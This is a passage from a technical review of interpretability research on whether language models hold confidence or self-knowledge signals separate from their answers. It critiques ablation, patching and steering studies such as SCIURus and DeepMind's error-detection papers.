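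A token-frequency neuron is a less convincing example of a separate confidence component than an entropy neuron because it can change the answer. Suppose "Canberra" has a logit of 5 and "Sydney" a logit of 4, and Sydney is ten times as common in the training text. A neuron that adds half the logarithm of each token's frequency to its logit raises Sydney by 1.15 more than Canberra, which puts Sydney first. An experimenter who ablated such a neuron only on questions with clear winners might see just a change in confidence and miss that the ablation also changes answers on closer questions.

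### A direction that improves calibration

A component can also be a direction that no single neuron represents. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, looked for such a direction in Phi-2, a 32-layer model. They multiplied the residual stream after each layer by the unembedding matrix to see what the model would answer if it stopped there. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy began to rise at layer 22 and levelled off at about layer 26. Calibration error kept rising until about layer 28 and then fell, although accuracy barely changed.

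They took the average direction in which the last three layers move the residual stream:

$$\hat{\mathbf{c}} = \tfrac{1}{3}(\mathbf{c}_{29} + \mathbf{c}_{30} + \mathbf{c}_{31}), \qquad \mathbf{c}_i = \frac{A_i - A_{i-1}}{\|A_i - A_{i-1}\|}$$

where $A_i$ is the residual stream after layer $i$. Adding a small multiple of $\hat{\mathbf{c}}$ lowered both the ECE and the largest gap in any one bin, without reducing accuracy. A direction computed from humanities questions also worked on other subjects and on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. But the method did not produce a useful direction in Mistral or LLaMA-2.

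The direction does not lie mainly in the null space, so Joshi and colleagues infer that it reflects a different mechanism from entropy neurons. They suggest that Phi-2 has a calibration subspace distinct from the one it uses for prediction. LayerNorm is a simpler explanation. Adding almost any vector to the residual stream increases the stream's norm, and normalisation then shrinks what was already there. If the model was overconfident, this shrinkage would improve its calibration whatever the direction of the added vector.

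To decide between these explanations, it would help to compare the intervention with a random direction of the same length and with a temperature chosen to give the same average confidence. The main results include neither comparison. They omit AUROC too, so they can't show whether confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. An intervention can also improve calibration without acting on anything the network uses, as temperature scaling does, so the result is at best evidence for a separate part.

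### Features for "might" and "could"

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* reports the most dramatic ablation result, the collapse of hedged answers mentioned earlier. Qwen3-4B answered questions about short stories in which an object is hidden, such as a pencil in one of three boxes. Some stories rule out two boxes, so the model should reply that the pencil *is* in the third. Others rule out only one, so it should reply that the pencil *might* be there.

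The study used features from a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce what a layer's neurons compute from their input. It ranked the features by two criteria: how much more active they were on one kind of story, and how strongly they pushed the output towards "might" and "could" or towards "is" and "did". It then suppressed the top 20 features for each kind of story on stories of that kind that the model had handled correctly:

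| Suppressed features | Correct on uncertain stories | Correct on certain stories |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 for uncertainty | 99% → 0% | Not reported |
| Top 20 for certainty | Not reported | 100% → 100% |

The study concludes that the model defaults to certainty, which many shared features support, and that a small set of dedicated features overrides this default when the story does not determine the answer.

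This is not a double dissociation, which would require that suppressing the certainty features impair performance on the certain stories but not the uncertain ones. Suppressing them impaired neither. Even the single dissociation is incomplete without the result in the upper right cell. The model would probably still do well there, because with the uncertainty features at zero it answered "is" or "did" to every uncertain story, and always answering "is" gets every certain story right. A general bias towards "is" could therefore produce the whole pattern, much as a person with a strict standard for saying "I saw it" can appear to have blindsight.

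The control with random features, which left performance flat on both kinds of story, is also weaker than it seems. The experimenters chose the 20 features partly because they raised the logits of "might" and "could", so removing them was likely to make those words less probable, whereas the random features were not chosen for any such effect. A fairer control would remove features that raise the logits of some unrelated group of words by the same amount.

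Testing an ablation on the same data used to choose its target can exaggerate the effect, even when random ablations have none. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) examined language models' failures on medical questions, and removed three chosen directions out of 4,096 from a model's activations. A probe's accuracy in classifying the answers fell from 51.4% to 25.8%, while removing random directions had no effect. But when the researchers chose the directions on one half of the data and tested them on the other, accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, so the apparent effect had come from overfitting. In the pencil study, the fall from 99% to 0% in the model's own replies is too large to dismiss as overfitting, but suppressing the features on new stories would give a better estimate of the effect's size.

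It is also unclear whether the ablation removed the model's information that the answer was open or only its ability to say so. *Abstention Geometry: Knowledge and Behaviour Are Dissociable*, a LessWrong post, reports that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has separate representations of whether a question can be answered and of its own tendency to abstain.

Some evidence suggests that the 20 features do more than make the model use the words "might" and "could". When the experimenters asked for "I don't know" instead, the model wrongly gave a definite answer on 82 of 300 uncertain stories. Tripling the strength of the features on those 82 changed 30 replies to "I don't know". But the experimenters boosted the features only where the model had been too certain, so a general push towards hedging could correct errors but not cause new ones. Boosting the features on the certain stories as well would show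 whether the model still distinguished certain stories from uncertain ones.

Numerical ratings hardly changed. The model gave the highest rating, 5, on 241 uncertain stories, and tripling the features changed only one of those ratings. The average probability of "5" on these stories was already 0.95, so the features may have been too weak to overcome it. A more direct way to test for lost information would be to suppress the features and ask the model to list every box the pencil could be in. If it still listed two, it would have lost only the expression of uncertainty.

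More importantly, these stories don't separate confidence from accuracy. "It might be in the blue box" is the correct answer to the question and describes the pencil, so a model could give it while being completely confident that it was right. The ablation therefore impaired one kind of answer and perhaps spared another. That is evidence that separate parts of the model produce the two kinds of answer, but it is little evidence about self-knowledge.

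### Features for known and unknown names

Information about whether a model can recall facts about a person or a film is closer to self-knowledge. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

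They then looked for sparse autoencoder features that were active on many names in one group and few in the other. They ranked each feature by its worst score across the four types of name, to avoid picking features specific to one topic, such as basketball. The highest-ranked features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one was active on the real film title "12 Angry Men" and another on the invented "20 Angry Men". On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the "unknown" features were more active and the "known" features were less active.

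Ferrando and colleagues tested the features on a version of the model that Google had trained to decline questions it couldn't answer. They asked 100 questions about unknown names of each type. Steering with the "unknown" feature made the 2B model refuse almost every time, and steering with the "known" feature made it refuse slightly less often and invent facts instead. They also removed the "unknown" direction from the whole network by subtracting it from every matrix that adds to the residual stream:

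$$\mathbf{W}' = \mathbf{W} - \mathbf{W}\mathbf{d}^{\top}\mathbf{d}$$

where the row vector $\mathbf{d}$ is the direction, with a length of 1. Refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The steering was very strong, since the added vector was about twice as long as the residual stream. Ferrando and colleagues controlled for this by steering with ten random features at the same strength. The removal experiment needs its own control, such as removing a random feature's direction in the same way. It also needs a test on known names. A drop in refusals on unknown names can't show that the ablation spared accuracy, because the model has few correct answers about them to lose.

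Other results in the same work suggest that these features do affect answers. When the model recalls a fact, certain attention heads copy information from the name to the end of the question. These heads normally attend more to known names, but steering with the "unknown" feature reduced this attention even when the name was famous. The feature therefore interferes with recall, and Ferrando and colleagues regard it as part of the mechanism that regulates recall.

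The model may therefore refuse either because the feature signals that the name is unknown or because the feature has stopped the model from retrieving anything to say. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by holding the heads' attention at its normal values during steering, as Stolfo and colleagues held LayerNorm fixed. If the refusals continued, the feature would have to influence them by a route other than the heads' attention.

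Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing work on Claude 3.5 Haiku describes such a route. Features for declining to answer are active by default, and features for known names inhibit them. Activating the known-name features on a question about an invented person led the model to make up an answer. This is evidence that the known-name features help determine whether the model answers. It doesn't show that they affect only that decision, or that they track the model's own knowledge better than they track how famous a name is. Comparing the features' activity with other models' errors on the same names would help test whether they track knowledge or fame.

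Ferrando and colleagues also searched for features that predict errors when the model does answer. The best one in Gemma 2B predicted them with an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on news reports that the cause of a fire was still under investigation and that a patient's condition was undisclosed. It therefore seems to represent missing information in general, not just information the model lacks, so it is a poor candidate for a mechanism dedicated to self-knowledge. They did not ablate this feature, so its AUROC is evidence that the activations contain information about errors, but not that the model uses it.

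### Three hundred features, one at a time

These studies all began with components that stood out. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* searched more broadly for features that affect calibration. It selected 300 sparse autoencoder features that were often active and whose activation strength correlated with the gap between the model's probabilities and the right answers, then ablated them one at a time.

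The average change in calibration error was 0.0125 percentage points, and the middle half of the changes lay between −0.005 and 0.028 points. For comparison, one of CORAL's models had a calibration error of 22.12% on one test, which the average ablation would have raised to 22.13%. Steering with a combination of the 128 features that had the largest effects lowered accuracy by 0.12 points and raised calibration error by 0.14 points.

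By contrast, when a probe read the whole activation vector, using its predictions to adjust the probabilities of the answer options raised accuracy by an average of 10% and halved the calibration error across three models. CORAL concludes that information about correctness is spread over many features.

The ablations alone don't establish this. Even the smallest autoencoder had more than 16,000 features, so the 300 were less than 2% of the total, and ablating features one at a time can miss those that duplicate one another. But the result is compatible with entropy neurons, because a single neuron can change the scale of every logit without carrying any information about correctness, and that information may have no single location.

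CORAL's gains also count against a simple separation between answers and confidence. Its probe estimates how far the model's probability for each option is from the truth, and correcting the probabilities with these estimates improved both accuracy and calibration. At least some of the information that can improve the model's confidence can therefore also improve its answers.

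## Comparing the effects of many ablations on answers and on confidence

CORAL searched for individual features that affect calibration. A researcher can also ablate every part of a network in turn, keep all the results, and check whether the parts that matter most for answers also matter most for confidence. If the two sets of effects match, separate mechanisms seem less likely.

In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of many ablations on answers and on confidence in eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce some behaviour. They tested whether a model can express uncertainty through the same circuits that answer the question, which they call the shared circuits hypothesis. The alternative is that separate circuits either clean up uncertainty signals from the answering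 circuits or compute uncertainty independently.

### A probe and three tests

Teplica and colleagues measured confidence with a probe. Each model answered every question 32 times, and they trained the probe to predict the share of correct answers from the last layer's output at the end of the question. If a model gets a question right 47% of the time, the probe should output 0.47. They call this output P(IK), the probability that "I know".

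The first test was causal tracing, a form of activation patching. It compares three runs on the same question:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the question normally.
2. In the corrupted run, zeros replace the input vectors for the subject of the question, such as "Google Street View".
3. In the restored run, the subject is still corrupted, but the experimenter copies the activation at one location, $\ell$, from the clean run.

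Let $m$ be the probability that the model gives the correct answer and $p$ the probe's output. The shared circuits hypothesis predicts

$$\frac{\hat m_{\text{restored}}(\ell) - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}}(\ell) - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A restoration that recovers half of the lost confidence should also recover half of the lost probability of a correct answer. If $p$ is 0.8 in the clean run, 0.2 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the restored run, and $m$ is 0.9 in the clean run and 0.1 in the corrupted run, then the predicted $m$ in the restored run is 0.5.

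The second test set the output of one whole layer to zero at a time. The layers were either attention layers or MLP layers, which contain the neurons. Here $m$ and $p$ are averages over many questions, and the prediction is

$$m_{\text{clean}} - \hat m_{\text{ablated}}(\ell) = |p_{\text{ablated}}(\ell) - p_{\text{clean}}|$$

If an ablation changes average confidence by 20 points in either direction, accuracy should fall by 20 points.

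Large models often withstand the loss of a single layer, so in the third test Teplica and colleagues removed several at once. In each of 2,000 trials, every layer had a 20% chance of being ablated. They then used linear regression to estimate each layer's effect on accuracy and on the probe, and checked whether the two sets of estimates were correlated.

They scored each match with R², the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for. They compared each match with those they got after shuffling the locations, and counted it as better than chance if p < 0.05.

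| Test | R² | Better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | Above 0.6 in most cases | 403 of 414 pairs of model and question |
| One layer at a time | Median 0.33, range −0.81 to 0.93 | 36 of 38 pairs of model and dataset |
| Random sets of layers | Range 0.06 to 0.53 | 31 of 32 pairs of model and dataset |

Causal tracing used CounterFact, a set of questions about named people and things. The ablations used TriviaQA, WebQuestions, MMLU and two parts of ARC, a set of school science questions. R² can be negative in the second test because the formula has no adjustable parameters, so it can do worse than always predicting the average accuracy. The median of 0.33 comes from the paper's text, but the 38 values printed with its plots have a median of about 0.52.

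Teplica and colleagues also tested a simpler prediction, that accuracy after an ablation would equal the probe's average output. This prediction beat chance in 27 of the 38 pairs, so average confidence often tracked accuracy even after an ablation. They conclude that the components used for answering and for confidence are largely but not entirely the same.

### How a network with many dissociations could pass

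Ablations are likely to have matching effects on answers and confidence because the probe reads the same last-layer output that determines the logits. Damage to any earlier layer can therefore affect both the answer and the probe's reading. A model might have a separate circuit that evaluates an answer after producing it, but a probe that reads the end of the question could not detect that circuit.

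The probe's output can also change when no information has been lost. If an ablation adds 1 to the sum inside the probe's $\sigma$ function for every question, an output of 0.70 becomes 0.86, but the questions stay in the same order of confidence. Training a new probe on the ablated model would show whether the information survived.

A few very damaging ablations can dominate R². Llama 3 8B has 32 attention layers and 32 MLP layers. Suppose that ablating any of three MLP layers lowers accuracy from 65% to zero and average confidence by 60 points, while ablating any of the other 61 layers raises or lowers confidence by 5 points and leaves accuracy unchanged. R² would be 0.87, even though 61 of the 64 ablations affected only confidence. The shuffling test wouldn't catch this, because only about one shuffle in 5,000 would match the three large accuracy drops with the three large confidence drops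 again. Teplica and colleagues acknowledge that zeroing an early or late MLP layer sometimes leaves a model unable to write coherent language.

The second test also ignores whether confidence rises or falls. If an ablation lowers accuracy by 30 points and raises confidence by 30 points, the formula scores it as a perfect match, although the model has become badly overconfident. Teplica and colleagues chose this rule because severe damage sometimes raises the probe's output.

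More fundamentally, the ablation tests compare accuracy with average confidence, not with how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. For Llama 2 13B on one part of ARC, the R² between accuracy and average confidence was 0.84, one of the highest in the study. Yet before any ablation, the probe's balanced accuracy at predicting which questions the model would get right was 50.1%, where chance is 50%. Balanced accuracy depends on a cut-off, so the probe may have ranked the questions better than that score suggests. But the high R² can't be strong evidence about self-knowledge if the probe captured so little of it.

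Causal tracing is done on individual questions, which avoids the averaging, but Teplica and colleagues excluded questions where the intact model gave the correct answer a probability of 5% or less. This removed about half the questions, including those the model got confidently wrong, which are the best cases for separating knowledge of the answer from confidence in it. In some of these cases, the probe seemed to follow the path of the model's wrong answer, which fits a first-order account.

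Some of the remaining questions showed a partial separation between the answer and confidence. For "What is the owner of Google Street View?", restoring the word "Google" increased the probe's confidence but made the correct answer, also "Google", less likely than in the corrupted run. This pattern was common when the answer appeared in the question. The attention heads that carried the answer to the end of the question were also often in different layers from those that carried the confidence information.

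Finally, answers and confidence could depend on the same layers but on different components within them. An entropy neuron and a neuron that promotes "Canberra" can be in the same MLP layer, and removing that layer removes both. The results are therefore evidence against a model in which whole layers serve only confidence, but they provide little evidence about smaller separate parts. They don't rule out separate signals either, since a second-order account also allows accuracy and AUROC to fall together.

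### Confidence may be easier to disturb

Teplica and colleagues noticed that their interventions usually changed the probe's output more than the model's answers. If ablations also do this, a search for single dissociations will find them even in a network with one shared resource.

Suppose every component supplies some of that resource, and losing a share $s$ of it reduces the network's ability to judge its answers by $s$ but its ability to answer by only $s^2$. Losing 10% of the resource then reduces the first ability by 10% and the second by 1%. A researcher who looks for ablations that reduce the first by at least 10% and the second by at most 2% will find every component that supplies between 10% and 14% of the resource. These components would look like self-knowledge mechanisms, but they differ from the others only in how much of the resource they supply.

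A search for the reverse pattern would find nothing, because $s^2$ is never larger than $s$. Researchers should therefore search in both directions and report both counts. They should also plot every ablation, since in this example all the points would lie on one rising curve.

The observation about the probe comes from causal tracing, where the intervention repairs a corrupted run, so it doesn't establish that damage affects confidence first. Work on making models smaller tests this more directly. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers from five models, starting with those that changed the residual stream least. Accuracy often changed little while calibration error fluctuated or grew. Llama 2 7B, for example, scored 43.4% on the harder ARC questions when intact and 43.0% with eight of its 32 attention layers removed. The researchers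 didn't choose these layers for their role in confidence, so a rise in calibration error with little loss of accuracy can be a side effect of general damage. But the study did not report AUROC, so a change in the scale of the logits could explain the rise.

Confidence can also change too little when accuracy falls. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) compressed three models by storing their weights less precisely or removing parts of them. When a compressed model got a question wrong that it had answered correctly before, it often gave the wrong answer a moderate to high probability. Under severe compression, confidence sometimes collapsed along with accuracy and sometimes stayed high. If both collapse, calibration error can fall, because a model that is nearly always wrong and has almost no confidence is well calibrated.

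Confidence therefore does not always fail first, and only random ablations in the same model can show how sensitive it is in a particular experiment.

### Why associated deficits are weak evidence

When two abilities fail together, neuropsychologists call it an association, and they have traditionally trusted associations less than dissociations. In Gerstmann syndrome, damage to the left parietal lobe causes difficulty with writing, arithmetic, telling left from right and identifying one's own fingers. These abilities may share a mechanism, or they may depend on neighbouring areas that the same stroke tends to damage. One patient who has lost only some of these abilities casts doubt on a single shared mechanism.

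Part of this objection doesn't apply to exact ablation, because the experimenter chooses where the damage stops, whereas damage from a stroke follows the blood supply. Teplica and colleagues also compared effects across every layer of a network, which is more informative than finding two deficits after damage at one site.

However, an MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, so removing a whole layer brings back the problem of damaged neighbours. An ablation may also disrupt the layers after it, which are intact but receive inputs unlike any they received in training. Neurologists call a similar effect diaschisis, in which damage to one brain area disrupts a distant area connected to it. Smaller ablations reduce the damage to neighbours, but not necessarily the disruption to later layers.

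### How much any two tasks share

Shuffling the layers tests whether the effects on answers and confidence match better than chance. A stricter test would compare these effects with those on an unrelated task, because some layers may matter for almost everything a model does. Teplica and colleagues did not make this comparison, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measured how much the circuits for different tasks overlap.

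They studied five models with up to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, and science questions from ARC. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much each component contributed to the correct answer and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the components that made the top 10% in at least half of the examples. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP layers as the components, and again with individual neurons.

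They then measured two properties. Consistency is the share of a typical example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. Specificity is how much more accuracy a task loses when the experimenter ablates its own circuit instead of another task's. The table gives results for two methods of estimating importance, EAP-IG and RelP, in that order:

| | Heads and MLP layers | Individual neurons |
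|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | 88.6%, 78.4% | 3.9%, 4.5% |
| Specificity (average) | 0.7 points, 5.4 points | 29.4 points, 26.8 points |

At the coarser level, each task used much the same components from one example to the next, but different tasks also used much the same components as each other. With the first method, ablating the circuit for science questions harmed addition about as much as ablating addition's own circuit did. At the level of neurons, the circuits were specific to their tasks but varied greatly between examples. Both patterns held when Li and Subramani used mean ablation instead of setting activations to zero. In Gemma 2 2B, sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neurons.

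With the first method, the coarse circuits of two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. This is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits that each contained a random tenth of the network's components would score about 0.05. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP layers.

The overlap between addition and science questions sets a high baseline for the shared circuits hypothesis. If two such different tasks share so many components, answering a question and judging the answer should share many too, especially since both start from the same text. Teplica and colleagues ablated even coarser units, because removing an attention layer removes all its heads. The two studies use different models and scores, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. But ablations would support a special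 link between answers and confidence only if their effects on the two matched more closely than their effects on answers and an unrelated task.

### When the circuits look different

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, found much less overlap for verbalised confidence. Their models answered a question and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. To find the components behind overconfident ratings, Zhao and colleagues replaced a wrong answer with the correct one and traced which components accounted for the resulting fall in confidence. They used the same method to find the components that retrieve facts. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the top ten components for overconfidence and the top ten for fact retrieval had three in common (a Jaccard index of 0.18).

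This suggests that partly separate components write the confidence rating, but not that they carry self-knowledge. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the wrong answer with a different wrong answer of the same type, confidence fell almost as much and the method found the same ten components. The circuit responded to whether the answer was the one the model had given, largely regardless of whether it was correct.

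The list also depended on the choice of examples. Zhao and colleagues had selected cases in which inserting the correct answer lowered confidence. In cases where it raised confidence, the method found ten components, none of them among the first ten. Two circuits for the same confidence rating therefore overlapped less than the circuits for confidence and fact retrieval.

Low overlap may also come from how the circuits were found. In Li and Subramani's study, the two methods of estimating importance produced coarse circuits for the same task that overlapped by only 0.23, while one method's circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether differences between circuits reflect different computations. The researchers had five models copy a token from earlier in a sequence, varied only how common the tokens were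 in the training text, and extracted 75 circuits. The circuits for common and rare tokens contained different connections, but a circuit found with one kind of token generally worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

Their method could detect a real difference. They trained small networks to follow either of two rules depending on a cue. In six of the networks, they confirmed by ablation that the two rules relied on different components. In those six, the method found circuits that differed in what they did as well as in their connections.

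The same kind of transfer test could compare answers with confidence. An experimenter would keep only the answering circuit and check whether confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones, then keep only the confidence circuit and measure the accuracy of the answers.

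## Moving the confidence signal by patching, swapping and steering

Ablation can show that a network needs a component to report its confidence, but not what information the component carries. To find that out, an experimenter can copy an activation from a question the model answers with high confidence into one it answers with low confidence, then check whether the reported confidence rises. Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind report such experiments in a series of 2026 papers. They conclude that language models evaluate their answers using information partly independent of whatever produced them, which would be a separate signal in the sense used here.

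### Confidence at the end of the answer

To study verbal confidence, Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer model, prompts containing a trivia question, the answer it had produced earlier, and then a request for a confidence label. The two most important positions in this prompt are the line break right after the answer and the colon right before the label. Because the activations at any token depend only on the text up to that token, the activations at the line break can reflect the question and the answer but not the request for a rating. A confidence signal there would therefore mean that the model evaluates its answers unprompted.

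In the first experiment, on steering, the researchers took the average difference in activations between high-confidence and low-confidence answers, then added it to the activations on 200 questions or subtracted it from them. This raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and in layers 30 to 35 at the colon. Steering one token after the line break had no effect, so not just any disturbance changed the ratings.

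The patching experiment worked like the causal tracing by Teplica and colleagues, but used questions where the model was highly confident. Replacing the answer's input vectors with averages from other questions lowered confidence to the lowest label. Restoring the original vector at the line break partly recovered the confidence, most strongly at layer 25. Restoring the vector at the colon recovered nearly all of it after layer 30, but this is less informative because the network computes the label directly from that position.

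Mean ablation disrupted the ratings only partly at either position, probably because other positions carry some of the same information.

The swap experiment tested whether the line break carries confidence or just the content of the answer. The researchers copied the line-break activation from a question the model was unsure about (say, one about a medieval battle) into one it was almost certain about (say, one whose answer is "Canberra"). This lowered the stated confidence, although the question and answer stayed the same. Copying in the other direction raised it. Swaps between two questions with similar confidence had much smaller effects. The researchers found similar results at the line break in Qwen 2.5 7B and on other sets of questions.

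So the activation at the line break carries information that helps determine the rating. That information may be a signal that the topic is obscure rather than an evaluation of the answer. Low-confidence questions are mostly hard ones, and moving the activation would transfer either signal. Swapping activations between a right and a wrong answer to the same question would be a better test, because the topic would stay the same.

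Finally, the researchers traced the confidence signal's route by blocking attention between positions, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking attention from the colon to the line break changed up to 21% of the ratings, compared with about 10% for a control position. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer in earlier layers changed about 20%. Blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer had no more effect than the control. This suggests that confidence information passes from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

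However, each of these blocks left about four in five ratings unchanged. With the original, longer prompt, blocking the link from the line break to the colon had no effect, perhaps because the information also travels through the hundred or more tokens in between. Kumaran and colleagues call this route dominant but not the only one, though the steering and swap results are better evidence that it exists than that it is dominant.

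### What token probabilities leave unexplained

The evidence for a second-order account comes from comparing activations with token probabilities. Activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in verbal confidence, while six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens explained 10%.

This comparison is uneven, because a probe at the line break reads 5,376 numbers from a position that helps produce the rating. More importantly, the additional variation in verbal confidence may not carry information about correctness. The average token probability predicted correctness slightly better than verbal confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71. Some of the additional variation could be noise or a bias, such as a tendency to give high ratings to answers about geography.

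Steering, patching and ablation at the last token before the answer had no effect on the confidence rating, and these results are harder to dismiss. The network computes the first token of its answer from that position, so if it also derived the rating from there, changing the activation should change the rating. The results rule out the simplest first-order account, in which the rating is a direct readout of the state that selected the answer. But the network might retrieve the same stored knowledge again at the line break, so a different location does not by itself imply different information.

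### Detecting errors

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean et al., 2026) tests whether the signal at the line break also helps a model notice its mistakes. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions and rated its confidence. It was then given each answer in a new prompt, judged whether the answer was correct, and gave a second one. Accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first answers to 79.2% on the second.

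The model accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 1.67. Kumaran and colleagues argue that a purely first-order system could not detect errors, because the answer it chose is by definition the one it assigned the highest probability.

That argument works for a choice between left and right, where the chosen option always has a probability of at least 50%, but not for trivia. A model's best guess at a trivia question may have a probability of only 30%, with the other 70% spread over dozens of alternatives. The model should then rate its answer as probably wrong, which requires no second evaluation.

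A first-order system could even reproduce these verdicts. Gemma's rates imply that it would reject about 93 of 1,000 answers, of which 15 would be right. A system whose best guess has a probability of 16% on those 93 questions and 82% on the other 907 would have the same d′ if its probabilities were well calibrated and it rejected any guess below 50%.

The relation between the verdicts and token probabilities is better evidence. If a verdict depended only on the average token probability, and a higher average made acceptance more likely, no other measure could predict the verdict better. But the average token probability predicted the verdicts with an AUROC of about 0.67, while the correctness of the answer predicted them with an AUROC of 0.84. The verdicts must therefore contain information about correctness that the average token probability lacks.

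Kumaran and colleagues put more weight on the results for wrong answers alone. Among these, verbal confidence predicted which errors the model would reject (AUROC 0.737), while token probabilities were at chance (0.481). A separate table in the paper gives 0.703 and 0.530, which leads to the same conclusion. The gap is large, but because all of these answers are wrong, it shows only how well the model's stated confidence agrees with its later verdict, not how well either tracks the truth. The two could agree because both reflect the same mistaken estimate of whether the answer is right.

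The researchers also patched and ablated activations while the model judged 1,000 of its answers:

| Intervention | d′ |
|---|---|
| Patching: no damage | 1.17 |
| Patching: answer replaced with averages | 0.09 |
| Patching: last answer token restored at layer 15 | 1.23 |
| Patching: line break restored at layer 30 | 0.89 |
| Ablation: no damage | 1.20 |
| Ablation: line break only, any layer | Within 0.07 of no damage |
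| Ablation: last answer token only, layer 27 | 0.82 |
| Ablation: both positions, layer 27 | 0.31 |

Restoring the line break recovered about three quarters of the lost error detection, but ablating it alone did almost nothing. The joint ablation showed that this is because the last token of the answer carries much of the same signal. Ablating only the line break would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion that it had no role. The last answer token is harder to interpret because it also carries the answer that the model has to judge.

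The same evaluation works on answers the model did not produce. When the prompt attributed wrong answers to a "candidate", d′ was 2.57 for plausible answers and 5.08 for unrelated ones. A probe trained on the model's verdicts about its own answers also predicted the model's verdicts about the candidate's obviously wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.84. The line break therefore seems to carry an assessment of how well an answer fits a question, whoever gave the answer. This assessment can give the model self-knowledge, but the mechanism is not dedicated to that purpose.

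### Whether token probabilities record the first-order signal

A result that token probabilities cannot explain is evidence against a first-order account only if those probabilities accurately reflect the signal that determined the answer. There are several reasons to doubt that they do.

One is wording. A model may put most of its probability on one author but split it between "Mark Twain", "Twain" and "Samuel Clemens". The chosen wording then has a modest probability, even though all other authors together have very little.

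An answer's token probability also depends on the text before it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* kept each answer and its verbal rating fixed and measured the answer's token probability after different prompts. Token probability had an average AUROC of 0.568 after a bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, while verbal confidence stayed at 0.702. This doesn't explain away the results of Kumaran and colleagues, who recorded token probabilities as the model produced its answers, which is the more favourable condition. But if the preceding text can change the ranking of answers this much, a single token score doesn't directly measure how strongly the model favours an answer.

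The probability of the chosen answer also doesn't show how likely the second-best answer was. Among 856 wrong answers that Gemma went on to change, activations at the line break predicted which new answers would be right with an AUROC of 0.614, compared with 0.475 for verbal confidence, token probability and verdict strength combined. Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the evaluation has its own access to the model's knowledge. But the probabilities used to select the original answer could also explain it, because they cover the alternatives too. If a model wrongly answers "Sydney" with 40% probability and gives "Canberra" 35%, it is much more likely to correct itself than on a question where its wrong answer has 40% and sixty alternatives have 1% each.

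*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, another paper in the series, shows how much the form in which confidence is recorded can affect the result. Kumaran and colleagues used GPT-4o's answer probabilities to predict when it would decline to answer. The raw probabilities gave an R² of 0.063, and temperature scaling the same logits raised it to 0.153. The 10% figure for verbal confidence could be an underestimate for a similar reason. However, rescaling is unlikely to raise the AUROC of 0.481 much, because it mostly preserves the order of the answers.

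A fairer test would sample many answers to each question, group them by meaning, and use each group's share of the samples as the first-order measure. If adding line-break activations still improved predictions of whether the original answer was correct, that would be strong evidence against a first-order account.

### Later evidence and shared circuits

Psychologists have another explanation of error detection, which falls between the two accounts. In this explanation, the process that made a choice continues afterwards, and later evidence exposes the error. *Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012) reviews experiments that Patrick Rabbitt and co-workers began in the 1960s. People reliably noticed their own mistakes, but less so when the stimulus appeared only briefly or another followed soon after. Rabbitt compared a decision to a committee vote in which late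 votes can overturn an early majority.

*Neural evidence accumulation persists after choice to inform metacognitive judgments* explains why the timing matters. In many models of decisions, a person responds once the evidence for one option reaches a fixed level, so right and wrong choices have equal support at that moment. Confidence based only on that evidence cannot explain how people realise they have just made a mistake, but confidence that includes later evidence can.

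A language model also continues to process its answer after it begins writing it. It selects the first token of "Sydney" after one pass through its layers, and by the line break it has processed the whole answer. Processing "Sydney" may retrieve the fact that it is a state capital, which the question alone had not. This late evidence would be a separate signal, since it played no part in choosing the answer. Fleming and Daw would count it as second-order, because they allow the states behind a choice and its evaluation to be separate even if they differ only in time. But it would not require separate parts, since the same layers could retrieve the answer at one token and evaluate it at another.

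This can also reconcile the DeepMind results with the evidence for shared circuits. Teplica and colleagues' probe, read at the end of the question, estimates whether the model is likely to know the answer, while activations after the answer can reflect the particular answer it gave. They also ablated each layer at every token at once, which would disrupt both retrieval and evaluation if the same layer does both.

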